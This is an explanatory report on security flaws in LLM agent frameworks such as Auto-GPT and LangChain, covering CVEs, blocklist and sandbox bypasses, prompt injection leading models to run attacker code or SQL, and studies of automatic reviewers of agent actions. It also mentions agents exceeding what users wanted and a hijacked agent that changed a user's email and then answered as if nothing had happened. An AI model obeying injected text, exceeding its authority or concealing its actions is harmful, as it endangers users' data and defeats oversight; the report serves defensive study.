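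The 60% in Yan's study is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, described in plain language with the amount of money or the recipient. Anthropic's testers saw commands, sometimes after dozens of earlier prompts. People probably review better when they get few requests and can understand them, though neither study tested this by changing one condition at a time. Auto-GPT's prompts were closer to those in Anthropic's study because they displayed commands and code.

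Users also know what they meant, while an automatic reviewer has to guess. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which its agent had done more than the user wanted, and the system missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row.

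Respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they divided their effort similarly. Of the 107, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they had not expected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, though an attacker can try to make a harmful request look routine.

Experienced users may also supervise an agent by interrupting it rather than approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works well when an agent gradually drifts off course, but it is much less useful against an attack like Positive Security's, where a single command may be enough.

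Despite these weaknesses, Auto-GPT's approval prompt was worth keeping. In the default mode, it gave the user a chance to refuse before a hostile page's code ran, which continuous mode did not. But the user also needed a reliable container, because someone approving dozens of commands would sooner or later approve a bad one.

### A list of forbidden commands

In June 2023, Auto-GPT's shell commands and the blocklist for them were both off by default, so the blocklist mattered only to users who had enabled shell commands.

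In a later version of the program, a user who turned on shell commands got a blocklist with two entries, according to AutoGPT's *Configuration*. Both were commands for acting as another user, usually the administrator. The agent could propose any other command, including ones that deleted the user's files. Users could add entries or switch to an allowlist, which permits only the commands on it.

Researchers at Positive Security reported on 20 June 2023 that the blocklist was easy to bypass. They thought it might still discourage the agent from using certain commands, which has some value against accidents. But they did not think the maintainers could make it secure while Auto-GPT accepted the full range of shell syntax, which the agent needed to make full use of shell commands.

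Blocking harmful shell commands with a list is difficult because a shell is a programming language. People can write the same instruction in many ways, combine several instructions in one line, and use one program to start another. An attacker needs only one form of a harmful command that the list's writer didn't foresee. A longer list helps a little, but it still only compares text, and the harm comes from what the computer does after interpreting that text.

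Two later CVEs followed from this weakness. NVD's *CVE-2024-1881*, published in June 2024, concerns AutoGPT 0.5.0, which checked only the first word of each command. An allowlist is normally the safer design because it refuses anything its author did not think of, but AutoGPT's allowlist used the same check, so it failed too.

CVE-2024-6091 followed in September 2024. According to MITRE's *Shell Command Denylist Bypass in significant-gravitas/autogpt* (2024), someone could bypass the blocklist in version 0.5.1 by writing a forbidden command's location on the disk in a different but equivalent way. NVD marks the first flaw as ending with version 0.5.1, so the blocklist apparently failed again in the release that had repaired it. The earlier repair was incomplete because it improved how the program checked commands, but the check still relied on their text.

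CVE-2024-6091 received a score of 9.8, compared with 3.1 for the console flaw. The higher score assumes that an attacker needs no account and no action from the user. That fits an agent running in continuous mode with shell commands enabled. In the default mode, the user would have had to enable shell commands and then approve the harmful one. Both flaws weakened a control protecting the user's computer, but the console flaw's score covers only the misleading text on the screen, while the 9.8 covers everything an attacker might do after getting past the blocklist.

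The public records also leave users unsure which versions are safe. MITRE's description lists version 0.5.1 as vulnerable, but the version range in the same record includes only earlier versions. A security scanner that reads this range automatically would therefore treat 0.5.1 as safe. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-257* (2026) lists 0.5.1 as affected and gives no fixed version. NVD's *CVE-2024-6091* (2024) links to a code change labelled as a patch, while OpenCVE (2024), a site that tracks vulnerabilities, lists no fix from the maintainers. The most likely explanation is that the maintainers changed the code but nobody recorded which release included the change.

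In auto mode, Anthropic's engineers instead told the reviewing model to judge what a command would do, including the contents of any script it would run. They also made auto mode ignore users' own permission rules when those rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code, though they conceded that their list of such rules would "inevitably be incomplete". A model that judges effects can recognise a harmful command in a form that nobody listed, but it also makes mistakes, and in Anthropic's experiment it missed 11% of dangerous commands. A simpler option for people who still run AutoGPT Classic is to leave shell commands switched off.

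## LangChain: model output run as code

LangChain's component for solving maths problems asked a language model to write Python code and ran the reply immediately, whereas Auto-GPT normally showed its user each command first. If a developer built a public website with this component, a visitor could type a question that made the server run the visitor's code. Researchers found similar flaws elsewhere in the library, and in July 2023 the maintainers moved several of the affected components to a separate package without changing how they worked.

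### A calculator that could run any program

The maths component, LLMMathChain, was one of LangChain's chains, with steps fixed in advance. NVIDIA gives the example of a user who asks for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The component handled such a question in four steps:

1. It inserted the question into a prompt template, a prepared text meant to make the model solve maths problems by writing Python.
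2. It sent the whole text to the model, which replied with a short program.
3. It passed the program to a Python interpreter, which ran it.
4. It formatted the result and returned it to the user. If the sequence starts from zero, the answer is 12.

Python was more reliable at arithmetic than the language models of early 2023, so it made sense for the model to set up the calculation and Python to carry it out. The danger came from an assumption about the program in step 2.

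A trust boundary is the point at which a program has to check data before relying on it. In LangChain, it lay between the model's reply and the interpreter, because a user who typed an instruction instead of a question could choose the code the model returned. LangChain had no effective check there. Its developers treated the reply as safe to run because they assumed the template would limit the model to maths whatever the user typed, but a template cannot stop prompt injection.

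NVIDIA's team demonstrated the flaw by displaying a file's contents, and noted that nearly any other Python code would have run too. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and expected other models to need slightly different prompts.

MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) has a severity score of 9.8, which assumes that the attacker needs no account and no help from another user. That assumption is reasonable for a public website whose visitors can reach the maths component, but not for a developer typing their own questions on a laptop. CISA assessed the flaw in February 2025 and listed its exploitation status as "none".

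### From a public report to a fix

The main events of 2023 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | A user reports the maths flaw in a public GitHub issue |
| 13 and 17 February | Two more reports follow |
| End of March | NVIDIA requests a CVE because the flaw is severe and has no fix |
| 5 April | MITRE publishes CVE-2023-29374 |
| 20 April | NVIDIA reports two more flaws, in components for web requests and database queries |
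| 21 July | LangChain's maintainers copy components with CVEs into an experimental package |
| 31 July | They announce the new package |
| August | NVIDIA publishes its account of all three flaws |

Attackers could therefore read about the maths flaw for at least two months before it was fixed. Auto-GPT's maintainers fixed both of its container escapes within two weeks of the first report. LangChain's contributors considered the problem but could not agree on a solution.

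Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes some of their attempts. The American consumer organisation had hired the firm Include Security to review an application that used LangChain. According to the firm, one early fix stopped some of the published attacks but still let an attacker run system commands, and other developers pointed out that it was incomplete. Contributors then discussed a restricted version of Python, a small container and WebAssembly, a format that can run code in isolation. A bot eventually closed three of these discussions, still unresolved, after they became inactive.

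The maintainers instead replaced the Python interpreter in the maths component with numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. A user summarising the history in a later GitHub issue wrote that "environmental issues" had ruled out the sandboxes. NVIDIA lists 0.0.141 as the first version in which its exploit no longer worked.

This was better than a blocklist. A component that answers maths questions doesn't need to open files or start programs, so the maintainers could remove those abilities without making it less useful.

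Numexpr itself had a similar flaw. OSV's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* describes how an attacker could execute code through the library's function for evaluating expressions. The security company Miggo explains that this function passed unchecked text to Python's evaluator, which can run far more than arithmetic. Numexpr's developers added an input check in version 2.8.5. OSV lists LangChain 0.0.308 as patched and notes that LangChain can work without numexpr.

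LangChain repeated the mistake in October 2023, when it added a component for symbolic maths, such as algebra, to its experimental package. The component relied on another maths library, SymPy, which also used Python's evaluator. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) records the resulting flaw, which became public almost a year later. Replacing Python with a maths library protects an application only if the library doesn't run text as Python.

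### Web addresses and database queries

The two flaws that NVIDIA reported on 20 April followed the same pattern, except that the model's reply was not Python code.

LangChain's APIChain component let users question an online service in ordinary language. The model wrote the address for a web request, and LangChain fetched it. In CVE-2023-32786, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write a different address. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes someone else's server send a request that the attacker chose. The server may be able to reach private pages on a company's network that the attacker cannot. OSV's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023) gives a severity score of 7.5 and adds that an attacker might inject content into later tasks, since the application uses the page it fetches.

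The other component, SQLDatabaseChain, had the model turn a question into a database query, which LangChain ran. In CVE-2023-32785, an attacker could get the model to write a query that the developer did not intend. The component exists to let the model write the query, so the developer cannot use the usual defence of a fixed query, but can limit the damage by giving the component a database account that can read only a few harmless tables.

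| Component | The model wrote | An attacker could | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMMathChain | Python code | Run code on the server | Replaced Python with numexpr in version 0.0.141 |
| APIChain | A web address | Make the server fetch other pages | Restricted requests to approved domains in version 0.0.329 |
| SQLDatabaseChain | A database query | Run other queries | Moved the component to the experimental package |

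The repair to APIChain was sound. In LangChain's source code, the component checks each address against a list of allowed domains before fetching it. The check applies to the address itself, so it does not matter how an attacker persuaded the model to write it.

But the repair took about six months or longer. The maintainers fixed a related flaw faster. On 13 October 2023 the security company Palo Alto Networks found that LangChain's tool for loading a whole website would follow any link in the site's published list of pages, including links to a company's internal network. No language model chose the address in this case. The maintainers added a list of allowed domains in version 0.0.317, twelve version numbers before they did the same for APIChain.

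The public records made both of NVIDIA's flaws harder to follow. OSV's record for the web-request flaw lists versions up to 0.0.155 as affected, although NVIDIA could still exploit it in 0.0.193. A scanner using that range would have missed many vulnerable versions. The database flaw received two CVE numbers, first MITRE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) in July and then NVIDIA's in October. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, now marks NVIDIA's number as a rejected duplicate, but GitLab's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023) still describes the flaw under it.

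### A user receives the alerts

On 10 July 2023 GitHub emailed a programmer to say that a serious LangChain flaw, CVE-2023-36258, might affect one of their private projects. The programmer wrote about it in the blog post *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023). Ten minutes after they finished the first draft, a second email arrived, this one about the database flaw.

CVE-2023-36258 concerned PALChain, a component that answered questions by having the model write a Python program and then running it. Its flaw was much like the one in the maths component, and automated scanning later found similar flaws elsewhere in LangChain. The blogger was not surprised that a framework able to run model-written code might run untrusted code. They called passing a model's output straight to Python "a very, very, very bad idea", even without an attacker, because the model could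 damage a live service or leak secrets by mistake.

The blogger had to work out from several CVE records and GitHub discussions that the flaws had a common cause. They also wrongly wrote that the maths flaw had been known since April "with no official mitigation", when version 0.0.141 had already fixed the exploit that NVIDIA found. The mistake is understandable, because MITRE's record lists no fixed version and links to an early attempted fix but not to the change that replaced Python with numexpr.

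PALChain's vulnerability records were also unclear. Tenable's *CVE-2023-36188* (2023) and GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) cite the same GitHub issue and proposed fix as CVE-2023-36258, so a developer could receive three warnings about one flaw and reasonably think PALChain had three separate flaws.

The blogger advised developers who did not thoroughly understand the risk to keep any chain that runs Python or database queries away from outside users. This advice was more useful than the alert, which only flagged the project as possibly affected. A project that used LangChain just to summarise documents could contain the vulnerable code without ever running it.

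At the time of the blog post, contributors were discussing a fix that would check PALChain's code before running it. The fix would forbid the code from loading other libraries or calling certain dangerous functions, and would limit how long it could run. The blogger welcomed the extra layer of defence but warned that it would not fully fix the flaw, and that a lasting solution would need a proper sandbox.

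### The experimental package

On 21 July, Chase submitted a code change titled "remove CVEs". It was meant to move all code with CVEs into the experimental package, with "Zero changes to functionality" (LangChain, 2023). The description listed PALChain, SQLDatabaseChain and the part of the `load_prompt` function that loaded prompts from Python files. The originals stayed in the main package for another week to give developers time to switch.

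Ten days later LangChain (2023) explained the decision in *Goodbye CVEs, Hello `langchain_experimental`*. The library had begun as a place to try out new uses of language models, and some of those uses were risky because they passed a model's output to other systems. Harm could come from an attacker or from a model's ordinary mistakes. The maintainers wanted the main package to be dependable enough for live products. They had been slow to accept experimental features and hoped a separate package would let them add these faster.

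This reasoning is partly convincing. Many developers used LangChain for tasks that didn't involve running code, and after the move they no longer had PALChain on their servers. Developers who wanted it had to install a second package with "experimental" in its name. Maintainers also cannot know whether someone will use a component on a private laptop or a public website, so they have to leave part of the decision to the developer.

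The objection to the move is that it did not protect people who still needed the components. They could follow the migration instructions, change a line or two in their code and end up with the same flaw. Vulnerability databases made this worse by listing the move as a fix. MITRE's record for the database flaw and GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) both give 0.0.247 as the first safe version of LangChain. Averlon's *CVE-2023-36258* gives 0.0.236 for the PALChain flaw, most likely because the maintainers added the check on PALChain's code in that version and removed both components from the main package in 0.0.247. The later number is correct for the main package but does not cover the copies in the experimental package.

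Consumer Reports ran into this problem with a different LangChain component. It wanted to let people ask about its product ratings in plain English, such as which lightweight snowblower scored highest, so it used an agent that wrote and ran Python to search tables of data. The agent had its own CVE, CVE-2023-39659, and NVD recommended upgrading to version 0.0.325 or later. Include Security read the code and found that the maintainers had moved the agent to the experimental package, where the published attack still worked. The function that was supposed to clean the model's code removed only spaces and formatting marks. Consumer Reports then reconsidered whether it needed to run Python and began trying other approaches.

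Include Security blamed automated tools and the loose organisation of open-source development for letting the problem slip through, and did not accuse anyone of bad faith. That seems fair, since LangChain had stated openly that the move changed no functionality. But the titles "remove CVEs" and "Goodbye CVEs" were misleading, because the change left the flaws in place.

Relabelling also works only if developers heed the label, and there was already reason to doubt that they would. LangChain's documentation warned that its data-table agents ran model-written Python and needed caution, but the user who raised the GitHub issue about these agents had seen several projects using them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and applications. The user also doubted that the maintainers could fix the agents the way they had fixed the maths component. An agent that works with data tables needs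 a library that can read and write files, so an attacker could still read and write files even if the agent were limited to that library.

The reorganisation was also incomplete. LangChain said it had moved "all components that raised CVEs", but APIChain was not on the July list and stayed in the main package. This may be because its CVE record did not become public until 20 October, although NVIDIA had reported the flaw six months earlier.

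The omission mattered because NVIDIA published examples of all three attacks in August. The LangChain team had approved publication, which NVIDIA justified partly on the grounds that the latest version of LangChain no longer included the affected components. But APIChain was still in it, and users had no repaired version until at least mid-October. NVIDIA did advise developers to avoid APIChain or write their own replacement.

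### Four rounds with PALChain

Researchers reported a way around the check on PALChain's code less than two months after it was introduced. LangChain analyzed the structure of the model's program for forbidden actions. Developers could forbid the program from loading other libraries and from using four functions that run commands or treat text as code. Like Auto-GPT's blocklist, the check relied on a list of forbidden names, but it was more sophisticated because Auto-GPT compared only the text of a command.

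Palo Alto Networks found that the check recognised the usual statement for loading a library but missed a built-in function with the same effect, so an attacker who could steer the model could still run commands on the server. The company reported this on 1 September 2023. The next day, the LangChain team put a warning on the experimental package's download page, and it then added more functions to the blocklist. OSV's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes the flaw as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-36258 and lists it as fixed in version 0.0.306.

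Two more CVEs followed in 2024:

| CVE | Published | The problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-36258 | 3 July 2023 | PALChain ran the model's Python without adequate checks | 9.8 |
| CVE-2023-44467 | 9 October 2023 | The new check missed another way to load libraries | 9.8 |
| CVE-2024-27444 | 26 February 2024 | The longer blocklist still missed several built-in features of Python | 9.8 |
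| CVE-2024-38459 | 16 June 2024 | The package gave access to Python without asking the developer to opt in | 7.8 |

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024), the blocklist missed eight built-in features, any of which could help an attacker run code. The maintainers had extended the list after the previous report, but like Auto-GPT's blocklist, it stopped only the attacks its developers had foreseen.

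The last repair took a different approach by requiring developers to opt in before they could get a tool for running Python. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024) attributes the lack of an opt-in step to an incomplete fix for CVE-2024-27444 and lists version 0.0.61 of the experimental package as the first without the flaw. Opting in makes developers take responsibility for running hostile code, though it does not make the code harmless. This is less misleading than a blocklist that seems to offer protection, but the developer accepts the risk on behalf of everyone whose data is on the server.

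Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, warned in its alert *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* that CVE-2023-44467 and a second flaw affected versions before 0.0.317, and advised users to install the latest version. That was safer than stopping at 0.0.317, which lacked the fixes made in 2024. But no update could make it safe to let strangers use PALChain on a server without a sandbox.

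### The flaws of 2025 and 2026

LangChain's maintainers disclosed three further flaws between December 2025 and June 2026. PALChain and the original maths component ran model-written code on purpose, whereas the later flaws were ordinary programming mistakes in saving data and checking file names, which the maintainers could correct without giving up the feature. As with the flaws of 2023, LangChain relied on data that a model, and therefore an attacker, could influence.

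CVE-2025-68664 was a flaw in how LangChain saves its objects, such as messages and prompts, as structured text and rebuilds them later. LangChain marks these objects with a reserved label. The saving functions should alter outside data that contains the same label so that it still loads as plain data, but according to GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), they did not. When LangChain loaded the saved text, it treated an attacker's data as one of its own objects.

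An attacker could use such an object to obtain passwords and access keys from the application's settings, because LangChain filled in secrets automatically when it loaded saved text. The attacker could also create certain LangChain objects that contacted other computers or accessed files, though an existing check limited these to objects from LangChain's own packages. MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3.

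The most common attack was through extra fields in a model's response, which an attacker could control by prompt injection. Developers could be exposed without choosing an obviously risky tool. The advisory lists twelve vulnerable uses, including one way of streaming a model's output and a feature that stores conversation history. Cyata, the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, stressed that it was in LangChain's core library. In 2023, by contrast, NVIDIA had been able to reassure developers that the flaws it found affected only particular chains.

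The maintainers fixed the saving functions in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 and also made loading more restrictive. LangChain now rebuilds only objects on an allowlist, fills in secrets only if the developer asks, and blocks a template format that can run Python. The maintainers warned that these changes would break some existing applications, whereas in July 2023 they had promised not to change any functionality. This was a marked shift towards safer defaults, though it came only after the report.

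CVE-2026-34070 involved `load_prompt`, one of the functions on the July 2023 list. The maintainers had at that time moved its ability to load Python files out of the core library, but left the rest of the function there. The function accepted file names from a prompt's settings without checking where they led. MITRE's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026) gives this path traversal flaw a score of 7.5. If an application let outsiders influence those settings, they could read files of a few types elsewhere on the server, but they could not run code.

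Version 1.2.22 fixes the flaw by rejecting file names that lead outside the expected folder unless the developer explicitly allows them. According to Corgea's copy of the advisory, the maintainers also declared the old functions obsolete and told developers to use LangChain's general functions for saving and loading. The maintainers had repaired those general functions in December, so the advice was safe only for developers with an up-to-date version.

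Other companies also build LangChain into their products, and users of those products have to wait for the companies to pass on a fix. According to Red Hat's entry in the MITRE record, by mid-July 2026 the company had issued updates for one version of its Ansible automation software and for OpenShift AI. It still listed OpenShift Lightspeed, an assistant for its cloud platform, as affected.

The June 2026 flaw affected agents more directly. One LangChain component lets an agent search for files within a chosen folder. According to GitLab's *GHSA-gr75-jv2w-4656* (2026), the component checked the folder where the search began but not the search pattern or the true location of the files it found. A model acting on hostile text could therefore reach files outside the folder. Unlike Auto-GPT's unchecked file name, this flaw let an attacker read files but not replace them. Some functions for loading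 prompts and agent settings had related problems, less than three months after the `load_prompt` repair. The maintainers fixed all of these in version 1.3.9 and said they had no evidence of attacks. The score was only 5.1, partly because an attack required local access and favourable conditions.

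## Eleven frameworks and 51 applications put to the test

Liu and colleagues tested whether flaws like those in Auto-GPT and LangChain were limited to those two projects. They searched eleven frameworks for places where a language model's output ran as code, then attacked 51 applications that were live on the internet. Ten of the frameworks had exploitable flaws, and the attacks worked on 17 of the applications. They first posted the study in September 2023 and published the final version in October 2024.

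### Tracing the code backwards

The researchers built a tool called LLMSmith, which reads a framework's source code without running it. LLMSmith finds each place where the framework uses one of the few Python functions that run text as code or start other programs. It then traces the calls backward until it reaches a function that the framework offers to developers. The path between the two functions is a call chain. One chain in LangChain starts with the function that creates an agent for answering questions about tables of data, and ends with Python running whatever the model wrote.

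A call chain shows only that two pieces of code are connected. The framework might always pass a harmless value to the dangerous function, or run the code somewhere safe, so the researchers checked the chains by hand and tried to exploit them on their own machines. They found 51 chains (coincidentally the same as the number of applications), and an attacker could use 44 of them to run code of their choice. The chains in each framework averaged between two and six steps, so most of the flaws were not hidden in complicated code. The paper gives two conflicting figures for LLMSmith's speed and two for its false alarm rate, so neither measure is usable.

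The search found 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. Developers confirmed 17, and the researchers received credit for 13 CVEs, six of them with a severity score of 9.8. The total includes each way of reaching dangerous code, even when several result from the same programming mistake. For instance, three LangChain functions for data tables share CVE-2023-39659, the flaw that Consumer Reports ran into.

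LangChain had five of the vulnerabilities, and PandasAI, a library that answers questions about tables of data, had three. LlamaIndex, which connects models to documents and databases, had two, as did MetaGPT, in which several agents work together on programming tasks. Langflow also had two, and attackers exploited one of the reported functions in 2025. All eleven frameworks were written in Python, and their GitHub stars ranged from 18 for pandas-llm to 159,000 for Auto-GPT.

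The researchers found more vulnerabilities as they examined more frameworks. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites an early version of the study with 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks. In *LLM4Shell*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2024, the team reported 15 vulnerabilities in eight frameworks.

### Attacks on live applications

Liu and colleagues then looked in two ways for applications that used the vulnerable functions and were open to strangers.

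First, they searched GitHub for projects that used any of six vulnerable functions from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI. They found 453, many of which gave a website address in their descriptions. After they discarded sites that were broken, were closed to the public or didn't use the vulnerable functions, 24 applications remained.

Second, they looked for applications whose source code they could not read. They took typical keywords, such as "data analysis", from the descriptions of the GitHub projects and used them to search two online directories of AI applications. They also collected some applications from social networks. They kept 27 of the 136 candidates. Most of the others did not work, charged money or required complicated registration.

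The researchers first asked harmless questions to see whether an application worked. They then checked whether it really ran code, because a model can invent a plausible result. To do this, they asked for calculations that a model is very unlikely to get right without running a program. After these checks, they tested whether they could run system commands, connect from the server to the internet and take lasting control.

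| Outcome | Source code public | Source code not public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack worked | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| The application malfunctioned | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| The application could not run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| The application restricted what users could type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The application ran code safely | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other or unknown reasons | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| All applications | 24 | 27 | 51 |

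Sixteen of the 17 successful attacks achieved remote code execution, and the other reached the application's database. In 14 cases the researchers could take lasting control of the server. In four of those they could also gain administrator privileges, and two of the four servers were already running the application as administrator. In seven of the 16 applications, the researchers ran their code without trying to trick the model or escape a sandbox.

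The researchers chose these 51 applications because strangers could reach them and because they used, or looked as though they might use, a vulnerable function. The sample therefore doesn't show that a third of all applications built on language models were vulnerable. A program that only summarises documents, for example, would probably not have been included.

For developers who did use one of the six functions, 17 in 51 understates the risk. Of the 24 applications with public source code, 17 worked properly, and the attack succeeded on 14 of those 17. The survey from December 2023 already reports the same application results, so the tests date from that year. A developer who put one of these functions on a public website in 2023 had very likely built something a stranger could take over.

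The researchers attribute the lower success rate against closed-source applications to the difficulty of attacking code they could not read. How they chose the sample probably matters as much. They knew that the applications whose code they could read contained a vulnerable function, but they had to guess about the closed-source ones, a third of which could not run code at all.

These tests ran on other people's servers. According to the paper's ethics statement, the researchers reported the flaws promptly and kept the applications anonymous, but the statement does not mention asking the owners for permission first. They did use a private copy of one application for the demonstrations that would have harmed its users. On that copy, an attacker who controlled the server could change the answers other users received, collect the OpenAI keys they typed in, or persuade them to download malware,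 even if they had asked the application nothing unusual.

Eight framework teams replied within a day or two, although their fixes often took much longer. Application developers who replied took two or three days on average, and some had protections in place within two hours. Application developers did not reply to seven reports.

### Keeping the model's code contained

The frameworks differed mainly in what stood between the model's code and the rest of the computer.

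| Framework | Protection | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's data-table agents, MetaGPT, Griptape, Lagent, langroid, Vanna | None | Remote code execution |
| PandasAI 0.8.0 and 0.8.1 | A home-made sandbox written in Python | Two flaws allowing remote code execution and one allowing access to files |
| LlamaIndex | None at first, then a fix | Remote code execution, then a way around the fix |
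| Auto-GPT 0.4.7 | A separate container each time the program ran code | No exploitable flaw |

Some of the unprotected frameworks happened to be slightly harder to attack than LangChain. They placed the user's question inside long instructions about the task, and a short hostile request among them often had no effect. Attackers could get around this with common prompt injection techniques. MetaGPT was one of these frameworks, and one of its two flaws was assigned CVE-2024-5454, with a score of 8.4.

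PandasAI's sandbox restricted the words and functions that the model's code could use and the environment it ran in. Liu and colleagues credited the developers with good security awareness but still found ways out of the sandbox. LlamaIndex had no such sandbox when the researchers reported CVE-2023-39662 in its component for querying tables. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but the researchers later bypassed the fix. The paper lists no CVE for the bypass.

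A sandbox like PandasAI's has to make part of Python unavailable to a program written in Python. This is difficult because a running Python program can inspect its own parts and use them to reach others, including some the sandbox's author meant to hide. Data analysis libraries make it harder still because they are large and were never intended to hold back hostile code. As with LangChain's check on PALChain, one missed route is enough to defeat the sandbox, and a new version of Python or of a library can open another. When the sandbox fails, the attacker's code can use everything the application can, because both run in the same process.

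When the model's code runs in an isolated process, the operating system controls whether it can open a file or connect to another computer, regardless of how the attacker wrote the code. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the operating system or the container software, or a careless setting such as the writable start-up file in earlier versions of Auto-GPT. Such openings are usually harder to find than a gap in a home-made list of forbidden words.

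Only one of the eleven frameworks relied on isolation. Starting a container for every piece of code takes time, and Liu and colleagues describe a significant loss of efficiency in Auto-GPT, though they do not report a measurement. In their talk they dismissed Docker as "time consuming", and home-made sandboxes and filters on users' prompts as "inadequate". The objection to Docker is much weaker than the other two, because people who use a chatbot already wait for the model to reply and may accept a further delay, whereas a sandbox that attackers can escape fails to isolate the code.

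Isolated code can also do less. A data-analysis tool needs its data and libraries inside the container, so the developer must decide in advance what to include. An attacker can then reach anything the developer includes. If the container holds the application's OpenAI key or a connection to its database, hostile code can steal the key or delete records without escaping the container.

Two of the 51 applications avoided the problem by running the model's code in the visitor's own browser with Pyodide, a browser-based version of Python. A visitor who types hostile instructions into such an application attacks their own browser rather than the server. Pyodide supports a limited range of libraries, and the first visit can be very slow because the browser may have to download a whole Python interpreter. The method also protects visitors less well than the server, since hostile text in a file that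 someone else prepared could still make code run in the visitor's browser. The researchers also suggested commercial services that run the code on separate machines in the cloud.

### A rating of how projects were run

An earlier survey had covered more projects in much less depth. On 28 June 2023, the day Auto-GPT 0.4.3 came out, the company Rezilion published security ratings of the 50 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub (SiliconANGLE, *New report highlights security vulnerabilities in open-source AI projects*, 2023). Rezilion used Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that rates a project's security practices out of 10. The projects averaged 4.60, and Auto-GPT scored 3.7 (Security Boulevard, 2023). The projects were less than four months old on average.

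Rezilion sold software for managing the risks of open-source code, so it had a commercial interest in alarming results. This matters less because the Scorecard is a public tool that anyone can run on the same projects. The greater problem is that the tool checks how developers run a project, such as whether they review each other's changes and maintain the code, but does not test whether an attacker can make the program run hostile code.

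Auto-GPT scored below the average, yet a later version was the only framework in which Liu and colleagues found nothing to exploit, because its developers had confined the model's code to a container. OpenSSF itself says the Scorecard is not meant to be "a definitive report". Rezilion's ratings are still reasonable evidence that very popular projects had not yet adopted routine security practices. Positive Security's trouble finding someone at Auto-GPT to discuss its report with is consistent with this.

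### Questions turned into database commands

Models wrote SQL, the language of most databases, as well as Python for these applications. In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues studied chatbots that turn a visitor's question into an SQL command. An early version appeared in August 2023 as *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. It examined the kind of flaw that NVIDIA had reported in LangChain's SQLDatabaseChain, and the researchers found that LlamaIndex's code for the same task was very similar.

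The researchers built a small job listings website with a chatbot that could read and change the whole database. With LangChain's standard instructions to the model, a visitor could see, alter or delete any data by asking the chatbot. The researchers then added instructions that forbade the chatbot to change the database or show one user another user's details. This stopped some attacks, but the researchers found others that succeeded in all 20 trials.

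An attacker could manipulate the chatbot without using it, because anyone could post a job listing and the chatbot read the listings when other people searched for work. Instructions in a listing could make it tell those people that there were no jobs. The attack worked every time against LangChain's simpler chain and in 60% of trials against its agent.

The agent was open to a more serious attack. Instructions in a listing made it replace another user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker reset that user's password. The agent then answered the original question as if nothing had happened. The chain could not carry out this attack because it ran only one database command per question. LangChain's agent could run several, which let it answer harder questions but also made the attack possible.

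Pedro and colleagues repeated the tests with seven models. Every model that worked reliably enough for a given test was vulnerable, although the email attack left visible traces or got stuck in a loop on two of them. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack and required more elaborate instructions, but it still did not protect the database.

The researchers hired two security analysts to test five real open-source applications, giving each analyst up to three hours per application. Unlike Liu and colleagues, the researchers installed the applications on their own computers, because they considered it unethical to attack live ones. The analysts found flaws in all five applications and succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. A small language model that the researchers had trained to write attacks succeeded in 11.

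Dataherald held up better than the other applications. Its code blocked every command that would change the database, so the analysts could not alter any data, though they could make it give false answers.

The researchers then wrote four defences for LangChain:

- A check on each command before it runs, which can allow only commands that read data.
- A program that rewrites each command so that it sees only the current user's records in sensitive tables.
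- A step that gives the model the user's own data in advance, so that it has less need to query the database.
- A second model that looks for hidden instructions in the database's replies before the first model reads them.

The first two are ordinary code and added less than two milliseconds each. The second model was much slower. In its best configuration it caught 99.55% of 1,120 attack texts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. This test was fairly easy, because many of the texts were reworded versions of the same attacks, and the analysts had written the originals for applications without such a guard. An attacker who knew about the second model could try to deceive it too.

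Checks on SQL can succeed where PandasAI's filter failed because the rule is much simpler. A chatbot that answers questions about jobs only needs to read data, so a program can refuse any query that does something else. Pedro and colleagues also recommend giving the chatbot a database account with few permissions, but they did not include this in their defences because a developer has to set it up in the database rather than in LangChain.

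### Programs that search for the flaws

Ordinary security scanners are poorly suited to finding these flaws. A scanner such as CodeQL traces data through a program to check whether an outsider's text can reach a dangerous function. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains that such tools stop tracking the text when the program sends it to a language model, because they do not treat the model's reply as something an outsider can influence. A scanner can therefore report no flaw in a program that runs an outsider's code.

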